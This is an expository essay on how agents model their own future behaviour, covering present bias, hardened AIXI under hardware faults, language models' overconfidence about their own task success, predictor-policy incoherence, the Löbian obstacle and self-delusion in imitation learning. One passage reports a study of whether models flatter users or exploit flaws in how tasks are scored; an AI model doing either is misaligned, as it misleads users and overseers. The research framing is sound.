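An agent that keeps putting off a report hasn't wasted any work on it. But in a project with several stages, a naive agent can also do the early stages and then give up. O'Donoghue and Rabin find in *Procrastination on long-term projects* (2008) that this happens when the later stages take more effort than the early ones.

For example, suppose a project yields a benefit of 20 some time after the agent finishes it. The agent must do the first half this week and the second half next week, and the two halves take a total effort of 12, measured in the same units as the benefit. With β = 1/2, a naive agent values starting at half of (20 minus the second half's effort), minus the first half's effort. Next week it values finishing at 10 minus the second half's effort.

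| First cost | Second cost | Value of starting | Value of finishing, when the time comes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | finishes |
| 11 | 1 | −1.5 | 9 | never starts |
| 1 | 11 | 3.5 | −1 | starts, then gives up |

In the last project, the second half counts as 5.5 when the agent makes its plan and as 11 when the work is due, so the agent gives up halfway, losing 1 and getting nothing. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and never start. It would lose nothing but miss a project worth 8 overall. If the sophisticated agent could put down a deposit of 2 that it would lose by giving up, it would start and finish. A naive agent sees no reason to pay for such an arrangement, because it already expects to finish.

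If the naive agent could choose among these three ways of dividing the work, it would pick the one it will abandon, because that one makes starting look most attractive. O'Donoghue and Rabin likewise find that people who can choose how to divide a project's work are prone to divide it in ways that lead them to start and not finish.

*Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017) gives the example of a student who must complete several projects to pass a course. A naive, present-biased student does one project in week 2 and plans to do one in each of the next two weeks, but reaches week 4 with two left and drops the course. A sophisticated student with the same bias foresees this and does one project a week. A sophisticated student who also hates to waste past effort gives up before the first project. This student foresees pushing through an exhausting final week to avoid wasting the effort already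 spent, and decides that the course isn't worth it.

### One film to see

Accurate self-knowledge can also make an agent do worse. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's second example, the same four films are showing, but the agent has a coupon for only one of them. The reward is immediate and worth 3, 5, 8 or 13, depending on the week.

An agent without present bias waits for the best film. A naive agent with β = 1/2 also plans to wait, but values that film at only 6.5 in advance. In weeks 1 and 2 the naive agent waits, because the current films are worth only 3 and 5. In week 3 it sees the current film instead, because that film is worth 8, which is more than 6.5.

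A sophisticated agent knows that it would give in during week 3. In week 2 it would therefore compare that week's film, worth 5, with the week 3 film, which counts as 4, and go immediately. Knowing this in week 1, it compares the current film, worth 3, with the week 2 film, which counts as half of 5, and sees the current one, the worst of the four.

| Agent | Writes the report | Cost | Sees the film | Value |
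|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | week 1 | 3 | week 4 | 13 |
| Naive | week 4 | 13 | week 3 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | week 2 | 5 | week 1 | 3 |

In both examples, the sophisticated agent acts earlier than the naive one because it expects less from waiting. Acting earlier helps when the agent is tempted to delay, but hurts when it is tempted to act too soon. The naive agent waits until week 3 because it falsely believes it will hold out for the best film.

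In this example, the naive agent's outcome is better even by the sophisticated agent's own preferences in week 1. At that point, the week 3 film counts as 4 and the current one as 3, so the sophisticated agent would choose the week 3 film if it could trust itself to wait. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on O'Donoghue and Rabin's choice to judge outcomes from a long-run view that weights all weeks equally. One could object to that choice on the grounds that an agent whose preferences change has no single standard of better and worse.

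The loss can be large even if the bias is small. Suppose a prize starts at 1 and grows by 10% a week for 25 weeks, again with β = 0.9. The naive agent takes it in week 24, when it is worth 9.0. The sophisticated agent knows it would also take the prize in week 24, so in week 23 it sees no point in waiting. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, so it takes the prize in week 1, when it is worth 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that a little uncertainty about one's own future bias might interrupt this reasoning, but they don't show that it would.

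The result also depends on having a single coupon. Suppose there are two coupons and three films, worth 6, 11 and 21. With β = 1/2, the naive agent sees the first two films, for a total of 17. The sophisticated agent knows that if it used one coupon now it would use the other next week, so it skips the first film and sees the last two, for a total of 32. Skipping commits it to keeping a coupon for the last film, because it can use only one a week.

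### When the hardware changes the action

An agent with no present bias can still overrate its future self, because something other than its preferences may determine what it later does. AIXI plans its later actions rather than predicting them, so it cannot expect its hardware to make it act differently than planned.

Wyeth describes a robot, suggested by Samuel Alexander, that cleans up after a nuclear disaster. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. A robot that reasoned like AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to "just behave properly". Suppose a contaminated room is worth 1 if the robot gets ten steps right and 0 otherwise, while a clean room is worth 0.5. If radiation has a 10% chance of spoiling each step, the robot has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of getting all ten right. It expects 1 from the contaminated room but gets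 0.35 on average, less than the 0.5 it would get from the clean room.

Repeated failure doesn't correct this mistake. AIXI learns how the world responds to each action. Suppose the robot decides to turn right, but radiation makes it turn left into a shelf. Its history then contains a left turn followed by a crash, which is what its world-model predicts for a left turn. AIXI is like someone who takes over a video game from a clumsy friend, learns nothing new about the rules from the friend's mistakes, and expects to make no mistakes themselves.

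The anvil problem is a fatal version of this error. An AIXI-like robot might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen, because none of its hypotheses can represent that its choices come from the computer the anvil would crush.

One reply is that people believed in immaterial souls for centuries and still took care of their heads. But people feel pain, and those who can't feel it often injure themselves badly. Engineers could give the robot a similar signal by lowering its reward whenever it came close to damage, though they would have to know which kinds of damage to watch for.

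Wyeth and Hutter proposed a more general repair, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every turn, the agent recomputes its choices from the beginning. It works out its first choice, combines that with the first observation it received, works out its second choice, and so on to the present. It then learns from this history of intended actions and real observations, and ignores the actions its body carried out.

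Suppose the robot chose to turn right 100 times in a contaminated room, and its camera shows that it turned left on 10 of those attempts. Ordinary AIXI would learn from 90 right turns and 10 left turns, each with its usual result. Hardened AIXI learns that choosing "right" in this room produces a left turn 10% of the time. AIXI never updates its self-model, but the repair puts the mismatch in the world-model, which it does update. Hardened AIXI can therefore predict the failure and stay out of the room.

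A theorem shows what the repair achieves by comparing two setups. In the first, hardened AIXI acts in some environment while a fault changes its actions. In the second, nothing interferes with ordinary AIXI, but the environment's rules include the same fault, like a game with a faulty controller. Every sequence of observations has the same probability in both setups, so both agents earn the same reward on average. If a computer program can describe the environment and the fault, the faulty game is already on AIXI's list of possible worlds, and AIXI can learn to play it.

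The theorem has several limits:

- It assumes that the agent recomputes its past choices perfectly. A real program can only approximate AIXI, and a later, better approximation might mistake its own earlier errors for outside interference.
- It shows that hardened AIXI does as well as ordinary AIXI would in the faulty game, but ordinary AIXI can do badly before it has learned the rules. To avoid the anvil, the agent needs some earlier evidence, for example from engineers who briefly and harmlessly tamper with its hardware. It could then infer that crushing the hardware would cause a permanent fault.
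- The agent still can't represent the idea that its choices come from a physical computer. It can only learn that the world sometimes changes what it does.

An agent that predicts its own actions, as Self-AIXI does, can handle the contaminated room without this repair, because it sees from its history that it behaves badly there and takes that into account. But Wyeth notes that hardened AIXI does better if a fault always swaps left and right. Hardened AIXI learns to choose "left" when it wants to go right. The self-predicting agent learns that going right has the best results, so it chooses "right" and goes left. Wyeth considers this a fairly reasonable answer, since the agent has at least identified the action it wants.

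### Language models that forecast their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to succeed at each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before trying them. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. The overestimate shrank steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

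A model can be too confident on average and still predict which tasks are harder for it. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that the model gave a higher forecast of success to a task it solves than to one it fails. Guessing gives 0.5, and most of the models scored higher. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that even a good score may not reflect much self-knowledge, because a score pooled over many tasks also rewards a model for identifying tasks that are hard for anyone.

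Barkan and colleagues then attached payoffs to the forecasts. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model could decline any contract, and it saw the results of those it accepted. It could solve half of the tasks on average, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

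The models' decisions were consistent with their forecasts. They accepted contracts when their stated chance of success was high enough, and were somewhat averse to risk. They lost money because their forecasts were too optimistic. For example, if a contract pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure, a model that gives itself a 70% chance expects to gain 40 cents. With a real chance of 40%, it loses 20 cents on average.

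Experience helped some models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose. Its forecasts fell only a little, but because it was cautious, that was enough to make it accept far fewer risky contracts. It had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. After nine contracts, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. Barkan and colleagues had switched off the models' hidden reasoning in these two experiments, because a model might otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast.

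In a third experiment, ten models, some of them allowed to reason, worked on 499 real software problems and updated their forecasts after every step. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident as it worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they failed. The reasoning models forecast no better than the others.

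### Before, during and after the task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems that typically require changing several files. A separate copy of the same model made each forecast. Before the work began, this copy could read the code but not run it. During the work it saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it reviewed the proposed solution. The table gives average forecasts in per cent.

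| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Before the task | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| A quarter of the way | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Halfway | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| Three quarters of the way | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| After the task | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| After, when told to look for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |

The models' confidence fell during the work, but about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Stopping an agent when its forecast dropped would therefore have ended many attempts that would have succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 went from overrating its chances to underrating them. Confidence rose again for all three models when a copy reviewed a finished solution.

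The finished solution may have misled the reviewers. In one task, the model had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, finding the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible-looking solution, it raised its forecast to 82%, but the solution failed. For every model, the early forecasts across all 100 tasks separated successes from failures slightly better than the later reviews did, though the individual differences were not statistically significant.

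Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the forecasts fell equally for good and bad solutions, so subtracting a fixed amount from each forecast would have worked as well. For the other two models, they fell more for bad solutions, which suggests that looking for bugs helped distinguish bad solutions from good ones, but 100 tasks were too few to confirm it.

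More recent models show mixed results. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents estimate their own final scores on large programming tasks. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points and gave themselves high marks even on tasks they failed. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes estimating a score in the mid-90s when the real one was below 50%. Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. But on one task, the two newer models each estimated about 70% when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

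Smaller models tend to overrate their future performance more. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks before starting. On one set of tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 because the models lowered their forecasts by less than their success fell. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) likewise found that the smallest of three models was the most overconfident, and that more reasoning made almost no difference. Although these agents overrated their own scores, they rarely turned down help from a specialist model that was worse than they were.

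### Overrating skill and mispredicting choices

These experiments mostly measure a different error from the naive agent's. The naive agent could have written its report in week 2 but chose not to, whereas Gemini 3 Pro could not have solved most of the tasks it failed just by deciding to. It overrated its skill or underrated the difficulty of the tasks, and we can't tell which from a forecast of success. Such a forecast could also be wrong because of a choice, for example if an agent expects to test its work and then submits it untested.

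The overconfidence doesn't seem to be simple favouritism either. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini models judge their own and each other's solutions. GPT gave its own solutions an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models were overconfident about both sets of solutions.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested predictions of behaviour more directly. It asked models about their own tendencies, such as whether they would flatter a user or exploit a flaw in how a task is scored, and compared the answers with what they did. The most advanced models were not detectably better at this than small ones. Their predictions improved when they saw the specific test questions, but were just as accurate when the models were not asked about themselves in particular. Their predictions also fitted the behaviour of smaller models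 about as well as their own. They seemed to know how AI assistants usually behave, but little about how they themselves differ. A planner that used such a self-model to predict its later choices would be planning for a typical assistant, and would go wrong wherever its own behaviour was unusual.

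## Underrating one's future self

A planner that assumes it will act like the typical agent will underrate itself if it is better than typical, which in the swimmer example means that p̂ is too low. It then avoids plans that need several good choices in a row, even though it would have made every one of them.

### Sink or swim

The swimmer example was designed to show this problem. In the version Wyeth published in July 2025, the swimmer can stay on the island because it doubts its later choice, and then it never finds out that it would have swum.

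Like Professor Procrastinate, the swimmer needs more confidence in itself when failure would be worse. It also needs more when the plan is longer. Suppose the sea is safe, arriving is worth 1, staying 0.5 and sinking 0, and the swimmer could give up at any of ten points along the way. To set out, it needs to be about 93.3% sure at each point that it will keep going, because 0.933¹⁰ is roughly 0.5. A swimmer that is 90% sure at each point values the crossing at only about 0.35, so it stays.

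An agent can also stay because it wrongly believes the sea is deadly, and AIXI can make that mistake. Wyeth finds the self-doubting swimmer more jarring, because its designer could have removed the doubt by making it plan all its later steps instead of predicting them.

### The three cards game

A program can underrate itself because it learned from worse players. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simple game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

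Suppose a model learns to predict players who choose at random. In 16 typical games, the player opens with a heart in 8 and wins 4 of those. In the other 8, the player opens with a diamond but wins only the 2 in which two more diamonds follow. So 2 of the 6 wins opened with a diamond.

One can turn this predictor into a player by asking it for the next card in a game that ends in a win, playing that card, and repeating. The player opens with a diamond only 1/3 of the time. When it does, it always plays two more diamonds, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues that way. It therefore always wins after opening with a diamond, but it chooses its first card as if its chance of winning after a diamond were 25%.

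The model is right about its training data, so a larger model or more games of the same kind would not help. Adding some expert players may not be enough either. If 10% of the players always chose diamonds and the rest played at random, the model would open with a diamond only 49% of the time. An opening diamond would still usually come from a random player, who would probably go on to lose.

The error grows with the number of good moves a plan requires. In a ten-round version where only ten diamonds in a row win for certain, a random player who opens with a diamond has a 1 in 512 chance of finishing the sequence. The model would open with a diamond about 0.4% of the time, although it would again play perfectly afterwards.

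Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. Karwowski and Douglas (2025) explain in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* that the model correctly works out which action would lead to a win if the players in its training data made the later choices, but it should assume that it will make those choices itself.

### Retraining a model on its own games

One remedy is to let the model play, train it on its own games, and again ask it for moves that lead to a win. In six typical games, the first version opens with a diamond twice and wins both, and opens with a heart four times and wins two. Half of its wins start with a diamond, so the next version opens with a diamond half the time.

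| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins after a diamond | Wins after a heart | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model trained on them | 1/3 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| After two | 2/3 | 100% | 50% | 83% |
| After three | 4/5 | 100% | 50% | 90% |

The model's diamond openings win twice as often as its heart openings, so each retraining doubles the odds of a diamond. In the ten-round game, the odds start at 1 to 256, and eight retrainings make them even.

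Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy if the original policy has some chance of taking every action in every situation. Karwowski and Douglas add that the average reward never falls from one round to the next. They also show that, when an action taken in a given situation always leads to the same next situation, the model after n rounds plays as if it had asked the original predictor for a sequence that would win n times in a row, counting the first model as round one. Three diamonds would always win n times in a row, while a sequence starting with a heart would do so with probability (1/2)ⁿ.

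Every action must have some chance of being chosen so that the agent can learn how well it does afterward. If the first model always played its most likely card, it would open with a heart every time. Its new training data would contain no games that opened with a diamond, so it could never learn how well it plays after one. The swimmer that always stays on its island has the same problem.

A model that correctly predicts its own later actions can still choose badly. In another of Karwowski and Douglas's examples, a runner chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail. On the ridge trail, the runner is certain to succeed if they later take the correct turn, and falls to their death otherwise. On the forest trail, the runner succeeds 75% of the time whichever way they turn. A model trained on random runners, and asked for a success, takes the ridge 40% of the time. If it knew that it would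 take the correct turn, but still chose each trail in proportion to its chance of success, it would take the ridge 57% of the time, although the best policy is to take it every time.

### Tests of incoherence

Douglas and colleagues used noughts and crosses to test the retraining of a Decision Transformer, a network that is told what reward to aim for and then generates actions. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games, told it to win, and had it play an opponent who moved at random. They then retrained it twice on its own games. In the table, a win scores 100 and a draw 50. Incoherence is the difference between the model's moves when told to win and its moves without that instruction, measured as a KL divergence, which is zero when the two are the same.

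| | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 71 | 62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one retraining | 82 | 68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two | 83 | 68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores improved, as the theory predicts. But incoherence fell after the first retraining and rose after the second, and when the model moved first, it ended higher than it began. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts only that incoherence will disappear in the long run, but it makes the better scores harder to attribute to better self-prediction. The original data contained every possible game once, so retraining also showed the model which replies a random opponent makes most often.

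Karwowski and Douglas later ran calculations on 140 small, randomly generated decision problems. Over four rounds of retraining, reward rose as incoherence fell, and the correlation within each problem averaged 0.98. With so few rounds, any two quantities that change steadily would show a high correlation.

Their more informative result is that the first model was more incoherent in problems where the best action for an agent that will play randomly afterwards often differs from the best action for one that will play well (the correlation was 0.40). Laidlaw and colleagues had already found that deep reinforcement learning tends to fail in environments where these two actions differ. Karwowski and Douglas suggest that the learning programs were making a similar error about their own later choices.

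Douglas and colleagues left tests on Decision Transformers and other sequence models to future work. They suggest that incoherence may help explain why language models need careful prompts to perform well, but they did not test this. They also propose using the weakness for safety: a developer could choose training data that makes a powerful model less likely to attempt certain complicated plans. This would be hard to combine with the usual methods of making AI assistants, which train a model on its own outputs and so tend to remove the weakness.

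### Why the theorems assume self-trust

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually matches AIXI if a strict condition about the agent's most damaging actions holds. They call this condition "sensible off-policy", Meulemans and colleagues call their version "sensibly off-policy", and Wyeth calls the original "reasonable off-policy".

The proof concerns the agent's shortfall, which is the difference between the best value it could get from a situation and the value it expects given its self-model. As the self-model improves, choosing the best present action gains less and less over the behaviour the agent had predicted. Call this remaining gain β. Today's average shortfall is then at most β plus γ times tomorrow's average shortfall after the worst action the agent could take today. The condition says that the shortfall after that action is at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the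 agent's usual action. If D is the largest average shortfall on any day, then

D ≤ β + γ(1 + α)D, so D ≤ β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 18 times β, so it goes to zero as β does. But if γ(1 + α) is 1 or more, the argument gives no upper bound on the shortfall.

The swimmer example violates the condition. Suppose the swimmer can jump on any day, staying forever is worth 0.5, and γ = 0.9. Once in the water, it could get 0.9 by swimming, but it expects only 0.45 because it thinks it is equally likely to sink or swim. Its shortfall in the water is therefore 0.45. On the island, jumping and then swimming is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the swimmer expects to stay and get 0.5, so its shortfall is 0.31. The shortfall after jumping is about 1.45 times the shortfall after staying, but the condition requires this ratio to be less than 1/γ, or about 1.11.

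Other numbers give the same result. Let B be the best value available in the water, E the value the swimmer expects there, and S the value of staying. It stays only if γE is no more than S, and therefore

γ(B − E) ≥ γB − S

The left side is γ times the shortfall in the water, and the right side is the shortfall on the island. Any swimmer that stays because it underrates itself therefore violates the condition.

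This supports Wyeth's objection that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion. Wyeth reads it as a disguised assumption that the agent knows it would swim, although it has never jumped. The theorem still shows that an agent with this sort of confidence can reach optimal behaviour by improving one action at a time, but it doesn't explain where the confidence comes from.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition would hold except in exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this for agents like Self-AIXI that consider every computable world and favour the simpler ones. For any fixed number of planning steps, they constructed an environment and a way of measuring simplicity for which the agent never learns to act optimally. Its actions are suboptimal even according to its own world-model, so improving that model would not be enough to fix the problem. They note that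 Wyeth pointed out the failure at about the same time, without a rigorous proof. Their result depends on choosing an unfavourable measure of simplicity, so it doesn't show that most such agents would fail.

### A replacement theorem with a gap

Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a clearer one, that the agent knows it will follow its own rule in every situation, including those it never visits. At the last step, such an agent will choose the best action. At the step before, it knows this and can choose accordingly, and the same reasoning works back to the present. The agent therefore plans as well as one that maximizes at every step.

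Wyeth's theorem was meant to show that an agent in a deterministic environment would be close to optimal if it gave a high enough probability, short of certainty, to the true environment and to following its own rule. Without that certainty, the agent could still learn from experience that something was interfering with its actions.

However, Wyeth later added a notice that the theorem is broken, and the notice was still there in May 2026. The proof assumes that the agent correctly values actions it never takes, but the agent may undervalue them. Wyeth thinks a special kind of reflective oracle might allow a repair, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

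Near-certainty can fail. Suppose the sea is safe, the swimmer's rule tells it to stay, and the swimmer is 99% sure that it follows this rule. It assigns the other 1% to having a fault that makes it jump half the time and sink whenever it jumps. The swimmer believes that only a faulty swimmer would jump, so if it jumped, it would conclude that it was faulty and about to sink. Jumping therefore looks worthless and staying is worth 0.5, so the rule does tell it to stay, as supposed. Raising its confidence to 99.99% changes nothing, because a jump would still rule out that it follows its rule.

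### Self-trust and the detection of faults

Wyeth sees a trade-off behind these difficulties. An agent built to trust its plans can't learn that something may alter its actions, and an agent that can learn this may distrust itself for no good reason.

Suppose the cleaning robot can choose between an easy room worth 0.5 and a hard room worth 1 that may or may not contain radiation. As before, the hard room takes ten correct steps, and radiation has a 10% chance of spoiling each one. The table shows what three robots earn on average.

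| Robot | If the hard room is safe | If the hard room has radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes it will follow its plan | 1 | 0.35 |
| Predicts its own behaviour correctly | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always expects a 10% chance of error per step | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second robot does best, but it needs experience to predict itself correctly. The third never enters the hard room, so it can't get that experience there.

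Moderate doubt doesn't always cause this problem. The robot should enter the room unless it thinks the chance of radiation is above 77%. But if a spoiled job is worth −9 instead of 0, that threshold falls to about 8%. Unjustified self-doubt is therefore most likely to stop an agent when failure would be very bad, which is also when ignoring a real fault would do the most harm.

Meulemans and colleagues avoid the self-trust condition by having the agent maximize over more and more steps as time passes. Its self-model then matters less and less, and the agent eventually acts almost as well as its world-model allows. But this also makes the agent more like the first robot in the table. Once it maximizes over ten steps or more, it assumes it will get all ten right, even in a room where it has often failed.

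Hardened AIXI comes closer to avoiding the trade-off because it trusts its own choices and can still learn about faults. This works only if it recomputes its past choices exactly.

Faults can cure unjustified self-doubt. Wyeth points out that if faults give every action some fixed chance of happening, the agent will come to value all its actions correctly. For example, suppose an agent can swim but doubts it. If a fault throws it into the water on 1% of days, it will first see itself swim after about 100 days on average. A designer could cause such accidents deliberately, but only where a wrong action does little damage.

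### Proving that a successor is reliable

A related problem arises for agents that take an action only if they can prove it is safe. Suppose a robot of this kind is deciding whether to hand its work to a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. To approve the successor, the robot tries to prove that everything the successor does will be safe. Since the successor acts only on proofs, the robot needs to show, for every action, that if the action can be proved safe, it really is safe.

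Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, prevents this. It says that if a system of axioms can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S. So if the robot could prove such a statement about the safety of every action, it could prove that every action is safe, including dangerous ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. The robot could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but if every generation did the same, the axioms would keep getting weaker.

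The robot's later self is also a successor, so the robot may refuse to rely on a decision it will make tomorrow. It then behaves like the swimmer that won't jump, but for a different reason. The swimmer has a false forecast, which seeing itself swim would correct. The robot may have no false beliefs, and a long record of safe decisions would not give it the proof it needs. That record could be enough if the robot would act on a high probability of safety instead of a proof.

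## When an agent treats its own choices as evidence

A swimmer who sees the local lifeguard dive in has some reason to think the sea is safe, because the lifeguard knows the currents. If the swimmer decides to dive in by tossing a coin, that dive is no evidence about the currents. An agent that confuses these cases will change its beliefs about the world whenever it acts. In the earlier examples, the swimmer's self-model (p̂) and world-model (q̂) were separate, and each could be right or wrong on its own. Here, a belief about the agent's own action changes its belief about the world.

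### A trader that expects every trade to profit

Douglas and colleagues give the example of an expert who knows which way a stock's price will move. The expert buys before every rise, sells before every fall, and always profits. A model learns from records that show each trade and its result, but not what the expert knew. If rises and falls are equally common, the model learns, correctly for these records, that the next trade is equally likely to be a purchase or a sale and that every trade makes a profit.

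Now suppose the model trades by following its own predictions. It buys or sells at random, so it profits only half the time, but it still predicts a profit from every trade. If a good trade earns 1 and a bad one loses 1, the predicted value of each trade is 1, while the average realized value is 0.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use the term self-delusion for the error an agent makes when it treats its own choices as evidence. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert always opens the box with the prize. A model that sees the expert open box 1 should conclude that the prize is there. But if the model opens box 1 itself without knowing where the prize is, the chance that it has found the prize is still 50%. If it treats its own action like the expert's, it will be certain of a prize whichever box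 it opens.

The two cases call for different updates once the agent has taken action a and seen outcome o:

Someone who knew θ chose a: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The agent chose a without knowing θ: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and do(a) marks an action that the agent itself set. The two formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. This factor appears only in the first formula because the prize's position influenced the expert's choice but not the model's. The agent should therefore learn from the effects of its action but not from the fact that it took the action.

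This depends on the prize being in place before the agent chooses. If someone always put the prize in whichever box the agent picked, the agent would be right to expect it there.

### Why bad results may not correct the error

Another of Ortega and colleagues' examples shows how self-delusion like the trader's can survive a few losses. In it, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. An expert who knows the best machine chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model of this expert has to play without knowing which machine is best.

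Suppose the model happens to pick machine 3. If it treats this as the expert's choice, its belief that machine 3 is best rises from 20% to 60% before it has seen any result. If the machine then pays nothing, the belief falls only to 33%, still above where it started. A model that correctly ignored its own choice would have gone from 20% to 8%.

Picking machine 3 multiplies its odds against any other machine by 6, while a failure to pay divides them by only 3. The deluded model therefore becomes more confident in machine 3 every time it plays it, even if the machine never pays. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each way of updating. In one deluded run, the model settled on the best machine, and in the other two it mostly played a bad one. With the correct update, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

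Language models can make the same mistake because they learn from text whose writers often knew things they didn't state. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, someone who names an author usually knows who it is, so the model may treat its guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeat the claim with more confidence.

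### Why more of the same data does not help

A million more of the expert's trades would only make the trading model more certain of its false lesson, because they would all show profits. A larger model would learn the same lesson more precisely. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence of actions and results, because the expert's knowledge would still have affected how often each sequence appeared.

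The problem is small when the model can observe what the expert knew. If the trading model could read the expert's sources, for instance, it would have nothing more to infer from its own trades. Otherwise, the model needs a different kind of training. Ortega and colleagues propose letting it act, asking an expert who knows the hidden fact what the right action would have been, and training the model on the answer. This requires an expert to be available during training. They leave open how to learn the right behaviour from old records alone.

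Douglas and colleagues showed that a model can also learn from the results of its own actions. They trained a small network to open a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten never changed, but those of the last five were different in each game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so the lock always opened after they set the last five switches. The network had no information about those five settings, but it learned to predict that the lock would open anyway.

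The researchers then trained the network on its own attempts, with failures marked as failures. The measured gap between its forecasts and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16% to 17%, since the extra training couldn't reveal a random code. The network had learned to stop expecting success. This is useful in itself because an agent that thinks it has opened a lock has no reason to try again.

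Ortega and colleagues warn that training a language model on its own text would only confirm its delusions. This doesn't conflict with the padlock result, because the padlock records showed whether each attempt had worked. A page on which a model has named Maxwell as the author doesn't show whether the name is correct.

The trading model shows self-delusion when it treats its own purchase as evidence that the price will rise. Douglas and colleagues see this as a counterpart to the error in the three cards game, where the model took a good opening card as a sign of poor play later.

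### When one's own choice is good evidence

Sometimes an agent's choice is good evidence about something it doesn't cause. Suppose two copies of a program are in separate rooms, have the same information, and must each cooperate or defect. The table shows what one copy earns.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | 5 | 1 |

This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. If the program contains no randomness, both copies will make the same choice, so each will earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. But if a copy treats the other's choice as already fixed, defecting looks better whichever choice that is. Two copies that reason this way earn 1 each.

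Cooperation can be the better choice even if the copies aren't identical. If the other player makes the same choice with probability r, cooperating earns 3r on average, and defecting earns 5(1 − r) + r. Cooperating is better when r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

In the trader's case, every recorded purchase also came before a rise that it didn't cause. The expert's knowledge produced that pattern, which disappeared once the model began to choose. The copies' choices, however, match because the same program produces both, and it still does when each copy decides. An agent that finds such a pattern in past data therefore needs to check whether whatever produced it will also produce the agent's own choice.

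It can be hard to judge how much control an agent should assume it has over another player's choice when the two are only similar. *Embedded Agency* considers the idea that an agent should assume full control over an exact copy's choice and much less control over a less similar agent's choice, but it leaves open how to calculate the amount.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

The two ways of updating correspond to two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory treats the action under consideration as evidence about the world, while causal decision theory considers only what the action would cause. Everitt and colleagues express the difference using a hidden state s, which may influence both the agent's action a and what the agent then observes, e:

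Evidential: P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

Causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The symbol Σₛ adds up the terms for all possible hidden states. Under both theories, the agent then chooses the action with the highest average value. The theories differ only in the last factor, the agent's belief about the hidden state. The evidential agent changes this belief when it considers an action, and the causal agent doesn't.

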